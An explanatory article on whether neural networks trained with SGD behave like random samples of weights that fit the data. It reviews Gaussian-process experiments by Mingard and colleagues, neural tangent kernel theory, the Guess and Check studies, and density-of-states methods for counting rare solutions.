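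### Why large regions may be easy to reach

The output of a network with hidden layers isn't linear in its weights, so this proof does not apply. Mingard and colleagues offer a looser argument, which compares the volume of weights that compute a function with the size of its basin of attraction (the starting weights from which training leads to it). A function's volume and basin could differ in size by a factor of ten or a hundred. But if the volumes of different functions differ by a factor of 10^20, a difference of that size will hardly change which functions are common and which are rare.

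They compare this to a finding in evolutionary biology called the "arrival of the frequent". RNA molecules fold into shapes, and far more genetic sequences fold into some shapes than into others. Evolution searches by mutation and selection, yet it finds shapes roughly in proportion to how often randomly chosen sequences produce them, because the common shapes turn up first.

There is also an argument from physics. Gradient descent with a small amount of uniform random noise will eventually visit weights in proportion to a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, and reaching that distribution may take far longer than anyone trains. Mingard and colleagues prefer the comparison with evolution because they stop training the first time a network makes no errors.

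Stopping at that moment leaves SGD at the edge of the region of fitting weights, while random search also draws from the interior. In the forum discussion, one reviewer pointed out that this difference may not matter much, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, 99.996% of the volume is within the outermost 1% of the radius. As the reviewer also noted, this doesn't show that SGD samples the edge evenly.

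The argument makes a prediction. If something makes the volumes less unequal, the match between SGD and random search should get worse.

### Calculating what random search would return

Random search would take far too long to find a network that fits 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues calculated its results with a Gaussian process. This works because the functions computed by very wide networks with random weights approximately follow a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this for networks with a single hidden layer in 1994, and others later extended it to deeper networks.

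A network's output for an image is a sum of contributions from all the units in its last hidden layer. When the weights are random, this is a sum of very many small random contributions, so over many draws of the weights, the output for any one image follows a bell curve centred on zero. The outputs for two images are correlated because they come from the same weights. Nearly identical images get nearly identical outputs, but the outputs for very different images may be only weakly correlated.

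A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a multidimensional bell curve. Its average output, which is zero here, and the covariance $K(x,x')$ for every pair of inputs describe it completely. The covariance function $K$ is called the kernel. For an infinitely wide network, the architecture and the distribution of the weights determine the kernel.

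We can then use algebra to condition on training data. Suppose the outputs for images A and B each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the correct output for A is 1. Among random networks that output 1 for A, the output for B follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so it is positive 98% of the time. If the correlation is 0.3, the output for B is positive 62% of the time.

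For many training inputs $X$ with right answers $y$, a draw from the posterior has the form

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr),$$

where $f_0$ is the function of a random untrained network. The second term corrects $f_0$ by just enough to give the right answers on the training data, and spreads the correction to other inputs according to their covariance with the training inputs. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that, for linear models, this way of drawing samples is equivalent to sample-then-optimize.

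Mingard and colleagues used −1 and +1 as the target outputs for the two classes. They drew outputs for 100 test images from the posterior and used their signs as labels. They also allowed noise with a variance of 0.002 on the training outputs, to imitate the small error that remains when SGD stops.

This stand-in differs from random search in two ways. It describes an infinitely wide network, while the real network had 1,024 units per layer. It also requires outputs on the training data to be close to −1 or +1, whereas random search requires only the correct signs.

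In other experiments, they trained with cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, and required only that the outputs have the right signs. That posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with expectation propagation, which tends to underestimate probabilities, and then multiplied the results by a constant to make them add up to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the digit network, but 97 for a small dataset of radar signals and about 115,000 for a network that classifies film reviews. With a correction that large, the plots can show whether relative probabilities agree, but not whether absolute ones do. They also calculated these probabilities only for labellings that the optimiser had found, so the cross-entropy plots could not show whether training misses labellings that random search favours.

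### A million trained networks

The main experiment used the even-or-odd digit network described earlier and its 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times with SGD and squared-error loss, each time from new random weights. They also drew a million labellings from the Gaussian process. Two networks count as the same function if they give the same label to each of the 100 test images.

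Of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both procedures. A labelling's probabilities under the two procedures typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples held 99.96% of the posterior's probability, so SGD found almost everything that random search would return. They held 97.70% of SGD's probability, so about one SGD run in 43 ended at a labelling that never came up in a million draws from the posterior.

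On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong and random search got 1.61% wrong. So in this experiment the optimiser's bias increased errors by about a sixth over what we would expect from the architecture alone.

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with other data and networks. The table gives the results for squared-error loss, for which they could sample directly from the posterior. "Shared" labellings appeared in both samples.

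| Task and network | Mean error, optimiser | Mean error, random search | Optimiser's probability on shared labellings | Posterior's probability on shared labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Clothing photos, convolutional, SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar signals, fully connected, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
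| Digits with 20% of training labels randomised, fully connected, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

(An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time. Adadelta, like Adam, is a variant of SGD. The tests in the last three rows used 50 examples instead of 100.)

In the clothing experiment, which has the most impressive-looking result, a single labelling came up more than 99% of the time under both procedures, leaving little else to compare. The low percentages for the film reviews are hard to interpret because the samples were only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 draws from the posterior, and two small samples from the same broad distribution overlap little.

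With the radar signals, almost every labelling Adam found also came up in random search, but more than half of the posterior probability was on labellings that Adam never reached. Adam's solutions were more concentrated and slightly more accurate.

The row with randomised labels shows the largest difference. On the same 50 test images, SGD had an error of 2.64% and random search 3.22% when the training labels were clean. Randomising a fifth of the training labels raised SGD's error to 13.4% and random search's to 5.80%. Small samples cannot explain this difference, because SGD also found nearly all of the labellings drawn from the posterior, while three-quarters of SGD's runs ended at labellings absent from the posterior sample.

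The argument about volumes predicts this result. Randomising the labels made the posterior less strongly biased towards a few functions, so the optimiser's own biases could have more effect. The close match on clean digits is therefore not a general property of SGD.

Random search also matches gradient descent more closely when there is more training data. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adagrad, another variant of SGD, on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, Adagrad had only about a 40% chance of arriving at a labelling that random search also found. With the larger training sets, the overlap was nearly complete and the two methods' probabilities correlated more tightly. Adagrad still had a lower average error at all three sizes: 2.68% against 5.29% for random search with 1,000 images, 1.24% against 1.98% with 5,000, and 1.14% against 1.61% with 10,000.

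The comparisons with cross-entropy loss showed a similar overall pattern but more scatter, perhaps because of the approximation. In one of them, Mingard and colleagues added a pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network that classified the clothing photos. This made the network's most likely labelling, which had one error, more probable both in the posterior and among networks trained with Adam. So the random-search prediction already included at least part of the benefit of pooling.

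### What theory says about very wide networks

Theorists can calculate the result of gradient descent exactly for an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. In this limit, each weight barely moves and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x'),$$

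where $\nabla f(x)$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to all the weights. In the infinite limit this kernel stays constant during training, and training on squared error ends at

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr).$$

This is the formula for random search with $\Theta$ in place of $K$. In the linear model from the start of this section, both kernels equal $x\cdot x'$, so the procedures agree. In a network with hidden layers the kernels differ, because $\Theta$ adds up contributions from every layer's weights, while $K$ corresponds to the last layer's contribution alone.

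*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that if gradient descent trains only the last layer of an infinitely wide network and leaves the others at their random starting values, the trained network is an exact draw from the random-search posterior. If gradient descent trains all the layers, the trained networks do not in general follow the posterior of any probabilistic model. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also treats exact agreement as a very special case.

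Images A and B from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.9 under $K$. If $\Theta(B,A)/\Theta(A,A)$ is 0.7 (a made-up figure), then after gradient descent on A, the output for B has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of $1+0.7^2-2(0.7)(0.9)=0.23$. It is positive about 93% of the time, compared with 98% for random search.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) describes a modified network for which full training does produce draws from a posterior. But the prior has the kernel $\Theta$, so it is not the distribution of functions that the network computes with random weights.

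Mingard and colleagues write that the linear approximation can be used to prove that gradient descent samples from the posterior. For their own prior, the proof covers only networks where just the last layer is trained. The match they found in networks with all layers trained is empirical and has not been proved.

Mingard and colleagues also drew ten million labellings of the digit test set from the tangent-kernel formula. The average error was 1.69%, between the 1.61% of random search and the 1.88% of SGD, but the probabilities matched less well than the errors. The formula's labellings held 77.5% of the random-search posterior's probability and only 65.8% of SGD's. The formula strongly favoured one labelling with two errors and missed many that random search and SGD both found fairly often. So SGD in a real network was closer to random search than to the idealised theory of gradient descent.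 They suspected that the theory's infinitely small steps might be responsible, but had not settled the question.

### Changing how the network trains

The random-search posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, batch size or learning rate (the size of the steps), so any change in results from varying them must come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues varied these settings for the digit network and called the differences second-order effects.

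With Adam and cross-entropy loss, average test error rose with batch size, from 1.13% for batches of 32 images to 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Multiplying the learning rate by four reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. It also made the most common labellings about as probable as they were with batches of 128, so the two settings gave similar solutions as well as similar test error. With squared-error loss, the error instead fell from 1.88% for batches of 32 to 1.22% for batches of 128, so smaller batches do not always make training better.

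The next table compares optimisers, all using cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128. "Overtraining" means training continued until the network had made no training errors for 64 passes through the data.

| Optimiser | Mean error, stopped at zero training errors | Mean error, with overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

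Adam and Adagrad reached labellings with very similar probabilities, as did Adadelta and RMSprop, but the two pairs differed noticeably. These groupings also depend on other settings, since Adam with batches of 32 behaved much like RMSprop with batches of 128.

Overtraining mattered less than the choice of optimiser. With cross-entropy loss, it also reduced the scatter between the optimiser's probabilities and the posterior's. On this task, 64 extra passes made training look more like random search, although an earlier comment under Skalse's post had suggested that more gradient descent might make it look less so. But some networks train for much longer than that after they fit their data.

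Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. The worst setting above had 2.6 times the error of the best, which would matter to anyone using the network. But every setting got less than 3% of the test images wrong, whereas a uniform choice among labellings that fit the training data would get 50% wrong. Mingard and colleagues argue that the architecture explains why overparameterised networks predict well at all, while the optimiser matters for further improvements.

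The exact differences also depend on which images are in the test set. With a different 100 images, Adam's average error was 1.62% instead of 2.20%. Mingard and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that RMSprop is the better optimiser for digits in general.

### How much can 100 test images show?

The test set had to be small for the experiment to be practical. Doubling the number of images roughly squares the probability of each labelling, so an experiment that took a million trained networks would take about a trillion. Mingard and colleagues used only two-class tasks for the same reason.

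In the forum discussion, one commenter at first did not accept the paper's conclusion and asked how test images could enter into a claim about the probabilities of functions. The reply was that the images serve only to sort networks into groups, and that their correct labels play no part. The commenter also objected that many plots showed large departures from equality and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. The plots clearly show that the architecture contributes to the inductive bias. To conclude that SGD contributes little, one would need to show that little of the bias remains after accounting for the architecture.

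After an exchange with Chris Mingard and a closer look at the paper, the same commenter changed their mind. A rough estimate from the plots showed that the vast majority of the inductive bias comes from the prior, but it was too imprecise to rule out a small contribution from SGD.

In the published numbers, a labelling that turns up ten times in a million training runs has a probability of about 10^-5. The average over all labellings is about 10^-30, so training makes this one about 10^25 times as likely as average. Random search predicts which labellings become this much more likely, and typically gets their probabilities right to within a factor of ten. It therefore accounts for about 25 orders of magnitude and leaves at most about one unexplained, although a factor of ten can still matter in practice.

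This comparison overstates the support for the random-search account, because almost any accurate method would do well on it. Suppose a method labels each test image correctly with probability 0.984, independently of the others. It would label all 100 correctly about 20% of the time and make one particular error, and no others, about 0.3% of the time. Both probabilities are also far higher than 10^-30. Two accurate procedures will therefore agree on most of the 25 orders of magnitude even if they have nothing else in common.

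The stronger evidence is that SGD and random search tend to misclassify the same images. Mingard and colleagues calculated how often each procedure misclassified each test image. A few images had much higher error rates than the rest, and these rates were similar under SGD and random search. Errors on different images were also nearly independent, so multiplying the rates for single images gave accurate probabilities for whole labellings.

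The 913 shared labellings are not 913 separate confirmations. Ten difficult images allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of right and wrong answers, and agreement on the ten error rates produces agreement on all 1,024 probabilities. Some of that agreement may come from the images themselves, since a badly written digit is hard for many methods. The main digit experiment is therefore good evidence that SGD and random search make similar mistakes on ordinary test images, but much weaker evidence that they find the same function more broadly, because two networks can agree on 100 typical digits and still differ on unusual inputs.

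### Do finite networks behave like the Gaussian process?

Another reviewer in the forum discussion called the Gaussian process approximation delicate and doubted that it would apply to real networks. Skalse replied that others had used Gaussian processes successfully with large image networks such as ResNet50. He also argued that it would be strange if Gaussian processes and trained networks both predicted well for entirely different reasons. That is a reasonable argument about the main source of the inductive bias, but we can't use it to estimate how much Gaussian processes and trained networks differ.

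*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found a larger difference in finite networks. It sampled weights with a Monte Carlo method that should visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Predictions from the posterior were systematically worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. They improved considerably when the posterior was "cooled", meaning concentrated more on high-probability weights, for instance with ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

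Cooling means raising the posterior to a power,

$$p_T(\theta\mid S) \propto \bigl(p(S\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\bigr)^{1/T},$$

with a temperature $T$ below 1. This exaggerates existing preferences. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at $T=1$, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable at $T=0.1$. If networks need this adjustment to predict as well as SGD, then SGD must be doing something that the ordinary posterior does not.

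*How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, says it is hard to tell whether the problem lay with the Bayes posterior or the sampling method. The sampler left out a standard step that accepts or rejects each move to correct for errors, so its samples may not have followed the exact posterior.

In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) proposed that the usual Bayesian models assume too much noise in the labels. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 are carefully labelled, and a second label for the same photograph would add little information. If a model's assumed rate of mislabelling is too high, it gives too much weight to networks that fit the training data poorly, and a lower temperature partly corrects this.

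*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputes the result itself. In its experiments, finite networks predicted nearly as well as possible without cooling, and cooling sometimes made them worse. It attributes the earlier effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or shifted ones.

The posterior in this dispute also differs from the one that defines random search. Wenzel and colleagues used a likelihood that tolerates some training errors, while random search rejects any network that makes one. Mingard and colleagues describe their own rule as a kind of low-temperature version of cross-entropy. Under that rule the likelihood is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Cooling would only shrink the typical size of the weights, which has little effect on the labels that a ReLU network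 assigns. So even if the result of Wenzel and colleagues holds, it doesn't directly measure the gap between SGD and random search.

The behaviour of a finite network's posterior needs checking, and a poor sampler can give a misleading answer. Mingard and colleagues suggested testing their Gaussian process estimates against better Monte Carlo samples. They had compared SGD with literal random search only in a tiny network with seven binary inputs.

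## What happened when researchers sampled networks at random?

With only a few training examples, researchers can run random search on ordinary image networks directly instead of approximating it with a Gaussian process. Two groups tried this and reached opposite conclusions about gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, argued that networks can predict well without the bias of gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment with smaller starting weights for SGD and found that SGD did far better than random search.

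### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 in a literal random search they called Guess and Check. The range needs some limit because, as Buzaglo and colleagues note, no uniform distribution exists over an infinite set.

If random networks fit as often as coin flips would, they get $n$ two-class examples right with probability $2^{-n}$. One success would then take about 65,000 draws for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. At that rate, collecting 2,000 networks that fit 16 examples, as Peleg and Hein did, would require testing about 130 million networks. With ten classes, one success on 16 examples would take about $10^{16}$ draws.

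Peleg and Hein point out that random networks can lean towards giving every image the same label, which makes them less likely than coin flips to fit a handful of examples from both classes. The number of networks that must be sampled still grows exponentially with the number of images, so both groups used Guess and Check only on two-class problems. Peleg and Hein include a check with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7, but their main experiments use at most 32 images.

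### A match with SGD, at equal loss

Some of the same researchers had already suspected that the choice of optimiser mattered less than people assumed. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Goldblum, Goldstein and others trained an image network called VGG13 with 11 methods that use gradients and two that do not. With all 13 methods, the trained network predicted far better than a linear model. But methods that improve a network step by step could still share a bias that Guess and Check, which samples whole networks at random, would not have.

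Chiang and colleagues first showed that there are bad solutions for SGD to avoid. In a toy problem with 11 training examples, they "poisoned" the loss so that SGD would fit the training examples but fail on five test examples. SGD found such networks, although nothing in ordinary training suggests that they exist.

The main experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, with more than 10,000 parameters. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. According to Chiang and colleagues, the network could fit the training images and still get 10,000 test examples wrong. Yet the networks found by Guess and Check predicted much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar loss.

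Once a ReLU network gets every training image right, multiplying its last layer's weights by a large number pushes the cross-entropy loss towards zero without changing any predicted label. The raw loss is therefore a poor guide to which of two fitting networks is better. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by scaling each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss. They sorted the networks into narrow ranges of this normalised loss, called bins, and compared SGD with Guess and Check inside each bin. Networks with a lower normalised loss predicted better, even though all of them fitted the training data perfectly.

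In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD "would perform much much better" without the bins, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses. The bins are a reasonable way to test whether gradients do anything special beyond reaching a low loss, but not whether SGD as a whole acts like random search. Random search draws from all the weights that fit the data, and few of those have a low loss. If SGD reliably reaches those few, it differs from random search, even if the networks that random search finds at the same loss are just as good.

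For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues tried two other optimisers that do not use gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best solution so far. The networks found by both methods predicted about as well as those trained with SGD. The researchers note that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods search locally, as SGD does, so the results can show that good prediction does not require gradients, but not that typical weights that fit the training data predict well.

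Chiang and colleagues concluded that the tendency to find good solutions is generic and does not depend strongly on the optimiser. Peleg and Hein describe this position as the view that the architecture contributes most and the bias of SGD is "only a secondary effect". Buzaglo and colleagues cited the result as evidence that sampled networks predict as well as networks trained with SGD in small experiments, and it helped motivate their theorem. But the theorem covers only random search, so it would hold even if SGD did much better.

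### How the size of the starting weights changed the result

Peleg and Hein trained LeNet on eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, and tested it on all 2,008 test images of those digits. They used each procedure to collect 2,000 networks that fit the training images. They ran SGD with cross-entropy loss, batches of two images and 60 passes through the data, without the usual extras such as altered copies of the images or a penalty on large weights.

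When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, it averaged 83.6% on the test images and random search averaged 82.8%. SGD's average rose to 96.3% with Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, which adjusts the size of the random weights to suit each layer. Random search's average stayed about the same. SGD also improved considerably when Peleg and Hein narrowed the range to between −0.2 and 0.2. They found the same pattern with the digits 3 and 5, and with photographs of birds and ships and of deer and trucks.

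The scale does not matter to random search because larger weights only rescale the outputs of a ReLU network without additive constants. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by 5 multiplies both final outputs by 5, so every image keeps its label. (With additive constants this is only approximately true, but the accuracy of random search was similar at every scale.)

Gradient descent does depend on the scale. Let $z$ be the amount by which the output for the right label exceeds the output for the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss on that image is

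$$\ln(1+e^{-z}),$$

and its slope with respect to $z$ has size $1/(1+e^{z})$. Suppose that a five-layer network with weights between −0.2 and 0.2 gets a training image right with $z = 0.01$. The slope is then about 0.5, so training continues to push the two outputs apart. Now multiply all the weights by 5, which gives a typical draw from the range between −1 and 1. Each of the five layers contributes a factor of 5, so $z$ becomes 0.01 × 3,125, or about 31, and the slope falls to about 3 × 10^-14. The output is also 625 times as sensitive to each weight as before, but the resulting step is still about 30 billion times smaller.

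So SGD from the larger weights practically stops as soon as the network fits the training data. Peleg and Hein tracked the gradient during training and found that it did become very small. They argue that Chiang and colleagues in effect compared random search with a version of SGD that stopped too early.

This may not be the whole explanation. Peleg and Hein found that the two averages were nearly equal even without loss bins when SGD started from the larger weights, whereas Chiang and colleagues wrote that SGD would do much better without the bins. The two groups' SGD runs therefore probably differed in more than the starting weights, perhaps in the learning rate or the length of training. Either way, SGD can find solutions that are much better than the typical random one, so it does not always match random search.

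With standard starting weights, comparing networks within loss bins also becomes almost impossible, because SGD reaches normalised losses so much lower than random search does that the two sets of losses hardly overlap. Peleg and Hein therefore looked at SGD after fewer passes. After one pass, which is only eight steps, its normalised losses were similar to those of random search. Its networks still predicted better than those from random search, both on average and at the same loss.

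### Training a network that already fits

Peleg and Hein used Guess and Check to find 500 networks that fit the 16 images of 0 and 7, then ran SGD from each one. Almost every network improved, and the average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Training would be unlikely to improve randomly found solutions this way if good solutions filled most of the volume of fitting weights.

The networks that SGD trained from a solution had about the same accuracies and normalised losses as those it trained from ordinary random weights. Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions SGD tends to find occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the images. This is strong evidence because both sets of networks have the same architecture and fit the same images, and differ only in the SGD training.

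The result also depends on when training stops. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training once a network made no training errors. These 500 networks already made none, so under that rule they would not have trained at all. In Mingard and colleagues' own experiment with 10,000 digits, training past that point made much less difference. Sixteen labeled images constrain a network far less, so SGD has far more room to improve it after it fits them.

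People usually keep training a network after it first reaches a perfect score, so Peleg and Hein's version of SGD is closer to normal practice. But the extra training does not explain the whole difference, because SGD was already ahead of random search after one pass.

### Why the two groups disagreed about width

Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by Guess and Check predict better when they are wider. If so, the architecture could explain why larger networks tend to do better. But Peleg and Hein traced this finding to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss.

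Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the network's two outputs for an image $x$. Chiang and colleagues divided it by the size of the weights in each of the $L$ layers:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert W_l\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that $g$ can change per unit of change in the input:

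$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_{x'}\lVert\nabla_{x}\, g(x')\rVert_2},$$

where the maximum runs over all the training and test images. With the exact Lipschitz constant, the size of this ratio would be a lower bound on how far the image is from the boundary between the two labels. The estimate can be too low, since the function may be steepest somewhere between the images.

The two corrections treat wide networks differently. A layer that passes $k$ values on unchanged has $k$ weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{k}$, which is 2 for 4 values and 10 for 100. But the layer does not amplify changes in its input, whatever $k$ is. Dividing by the Frobenius norm therefore makes a wide network look more sensitive than it is. For a wide network to fall in the same loss bin as a narrow one, its training images may have to be further from the boundary, so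 the wide networks in that bin can be unusually good.

Peleg and Hein also found that, for the same random networks, accuracy within a fixed loss bin rose with width when they used the weight norms but fell when they used the Lipschitz estimate. Some bins contained no networks at some widths.

Peleg and Hein consider their own correction more accurate, but they base their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all the fitting networks, which needs no correction. They compared versions of LeNet with 269 to 43,746 parameters on the digits, and repeated the comparison with a fully connected network and a small residual network. In every case, SGD was more accurate in wider networks, while the accuracy of random search hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10.

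The chance that a random network fits the training images also stayed about the same as width increased. This agrees with the bound by Valle Pérez and colleagues, in which that chance is the only term that depends on the network. So on these tasks the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Peleg and Hein also found that training images were further from the decision boundary in wider networks trained with SGD, which may partly explain the benefit.

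### Depth hurt both procedures

To study depth, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet of one-third the normal width and removed its largest layer, then the next largest, until only one convolutional layer and the output layer remained. For the digits, this reduced the network from 4,753 parameters to 198. Among networks found by random search, the deeper ones consistently predicted worse. With SGD, added depth either made little difference or made predictions worse, depending on the network and the images.

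Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance, which suggests that their random weights compute more complex functions. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from extra layers to the architecture because it appears even without an optimiser. SGD compensated for the extra layers in LeNet on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, but on harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5, it did worse with them, as random search did.

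The researchers do not claim that depth is harmful in general. With enough data, deeper networks often predict very well. The researchers suspect that the same is true of random search, but sampling takes too much compute for them to check this directly. Results from other settings already differ. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, Guess and Check gets worse with width and better with depth.

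### What so few examples can settle

Both studies support the claim that the architecture has a useful bias of its own, but on the task with 16 images it is hard to call the optimiser's contribution secondary. A uniform choice among the labellings that fit would get half of the test images wrong, while random search gets 17.2% wrong and SGD with standard starting weights gets 3.7% wrong. The architecture therefore cuts the error by 33 percentage points, a factor of 2.9, and the optimiser cuts it by another 13 or 14 points, a factor of 4.6.

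The evidence against a match is also stronger than the evidence for one. If $P_{SGD}$ and $P_B$ were the same, their average scores would be too, so averages of 96.3% and 82.8% establish that they differ. The similar scores from the larger starting weights do not establish that they agree, because two procedures can both average 83% while preferring quite different functions. Pakman and colleagues review the dispute and report Peleg and Hein's explanation of the earlier result without contesting it. They cite no reply from Chiang's group.

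Neither study can determine how large the difference is for networks trained on thousands of examples. Sixteen images rule out few functions, so both good and bad solutions still fit them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives an example from MNIST, where weights found with the full training set also fit 1% of it, but training on only that 1% never reaches them. Peleg and Hein found something similar in their narrowest network. Training it on 400 images gave weights that predicted well, but SGD does not find such weights when it has only a few images.

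The theorems about random search do not help with so little data either. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that randomly drawn ReLU networks with continuous weights predict well if a much smaller network explains the data. The bound on their error grows with the network's width times its depth, divided by the number of examples. Width times depth is already 480 for a network with four hidden layers of 120 units, so 32 examples are far too few for a useful guarantee. Pakman and colleagues used a different sampling method to reach 600 examples, and found that SGD's lead over random search generally shrank as the training set grew.

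## How does the answer change with data, width and depth?

Random search did badly in experiments with a few dozen images, and its closest match with SGD came from a Gaussian process conditioned on 10,000 images. Drawing networks one at a time isn't practical for testing dataset sizes in between, since fitting just 300 images from ten classes could take about 10^300 draws. Physicists have a similar problem when the states of a material they want to study are too rare to appear in a random sample, and some of their methods for counting such states also work on neural networks.

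### Counting solutions that are too rare to draw

Physicists often start from the density of states, which is the number of arrangements of a system at each energy. For a network, two scores can replace the energy: the accuracy on the training set, $A$, and the accuracy on a test set, $Q$. The density of states $g(A,Q)$ is then the number of weight settings with those two scores, or their volume if the weights vary continuously. Random search returns a network with test accuracy $Q$ with probability

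$$\frac{g(A_{\max},Q)}{\sum_{Q'} g(A_{\max},Q')},$$

where $A_{\max}$ means that the network gets every training example right.

For the toy unit with 27 settings, we can find $g$ by counting. Fifteen settings fit both training inputs. If the correct rule is "always 0", 12 of them also get both unseen inputs right, two get one right and one gets neither. These three counts are the values of $g$ at perfect training accuracy.

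An algorithm that Wang and Landau published in 2001 estimates $g$ without going through all the settings. It walks at random through the weights, with a running estimate of $g$ for every pair of scores. All the estimates start at 1, and the walk repeats these steps:

1. Change a few randomly chosen weights and compute the scores of the new network.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\; g_{old}/g_{new})$, using the current estimates for the old and new scores. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
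3. Multiply the estimate for the current scores by a factor $f$, which starts at $e \approx 2.718$, and add one to a tally of visits to those scores.
4. Once the tallies are nearly equal (for instance, when the smallest is at least 80% of the average), reset them to zero, replace $f$ with its square root and continue.

The second step steers the walk towards rare scores. Suppose the estimates for the toy unit are correct. The walk always accepts a move from a setting that gets both unseen inputs right to a setting that gets one right, because 12/2 is more than 1. It accepts the reverse move only one time in six. Six times as many settings get both right, so the two effects cancel and the walk visits the two scores equally often. If the estimate for a score is too low, the walk spends too long at that score, and the third step raises the estimate until the visits even out.

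Because every visit multiplies an estimate, the estimates can quickly cover an enormous range. In the first stage, only about 690 extra visits produce a ratio of 10^300. These early estimates are rough, so the algorithm then repeatedly reduces $f$. It finds $g$ only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the formula for random search.

### Typical solutions with plenty of data

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used the algorithm to measure entropy for a small fully connected network on a toy problem whose data points lie along spirals. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of weights with given scores. Among networks with no training errors or a very low training loss, the highest-entropy group had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

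Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied the approach to networks with up to a million parameters, trained on arithmetic, tables of real-world data, image recognition and language modelling. They combined the Wang-Landau method with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating how atoms move, using the weights in place of the atoms' positions and the training loss in place of energy. To keep the volumes finite, they confined every weight to $\pm 2/\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the network's width. For a width of 100, that is −0.2 to 0.2.

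The researchers compared the test score that had the largest volume at a given low training loss with the score that SGD reached. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), reports that the high-entropy networks generally did better than those from SGD and other conventional training. Pakman and colleagues describe the result a little more cautiously, saying that many of the models had a peak at test scores similar to or better than those of carefully tuned SGD.

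This supports the volume hypothesis, since typical low-loss weights predicted well, but it doesn't show that SGD behaves like random search. If typical solutions predict better than the ones SGD finds, SGD is reaching atypical solutions that predict slightly worse.

The results also concern networks with low loss, while random search accepts any network that makes no training errors. The fixed range limits how far a network can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, so it can reach a very low loss only by clearly separating the right labels from the wrong ones. Such networks are probably a small and unusually good subset of those that fit the training data, as they were in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. So the typical low-loss solutions that Yang and colleagues found could be good even if random search did worse than SGD on the same task.

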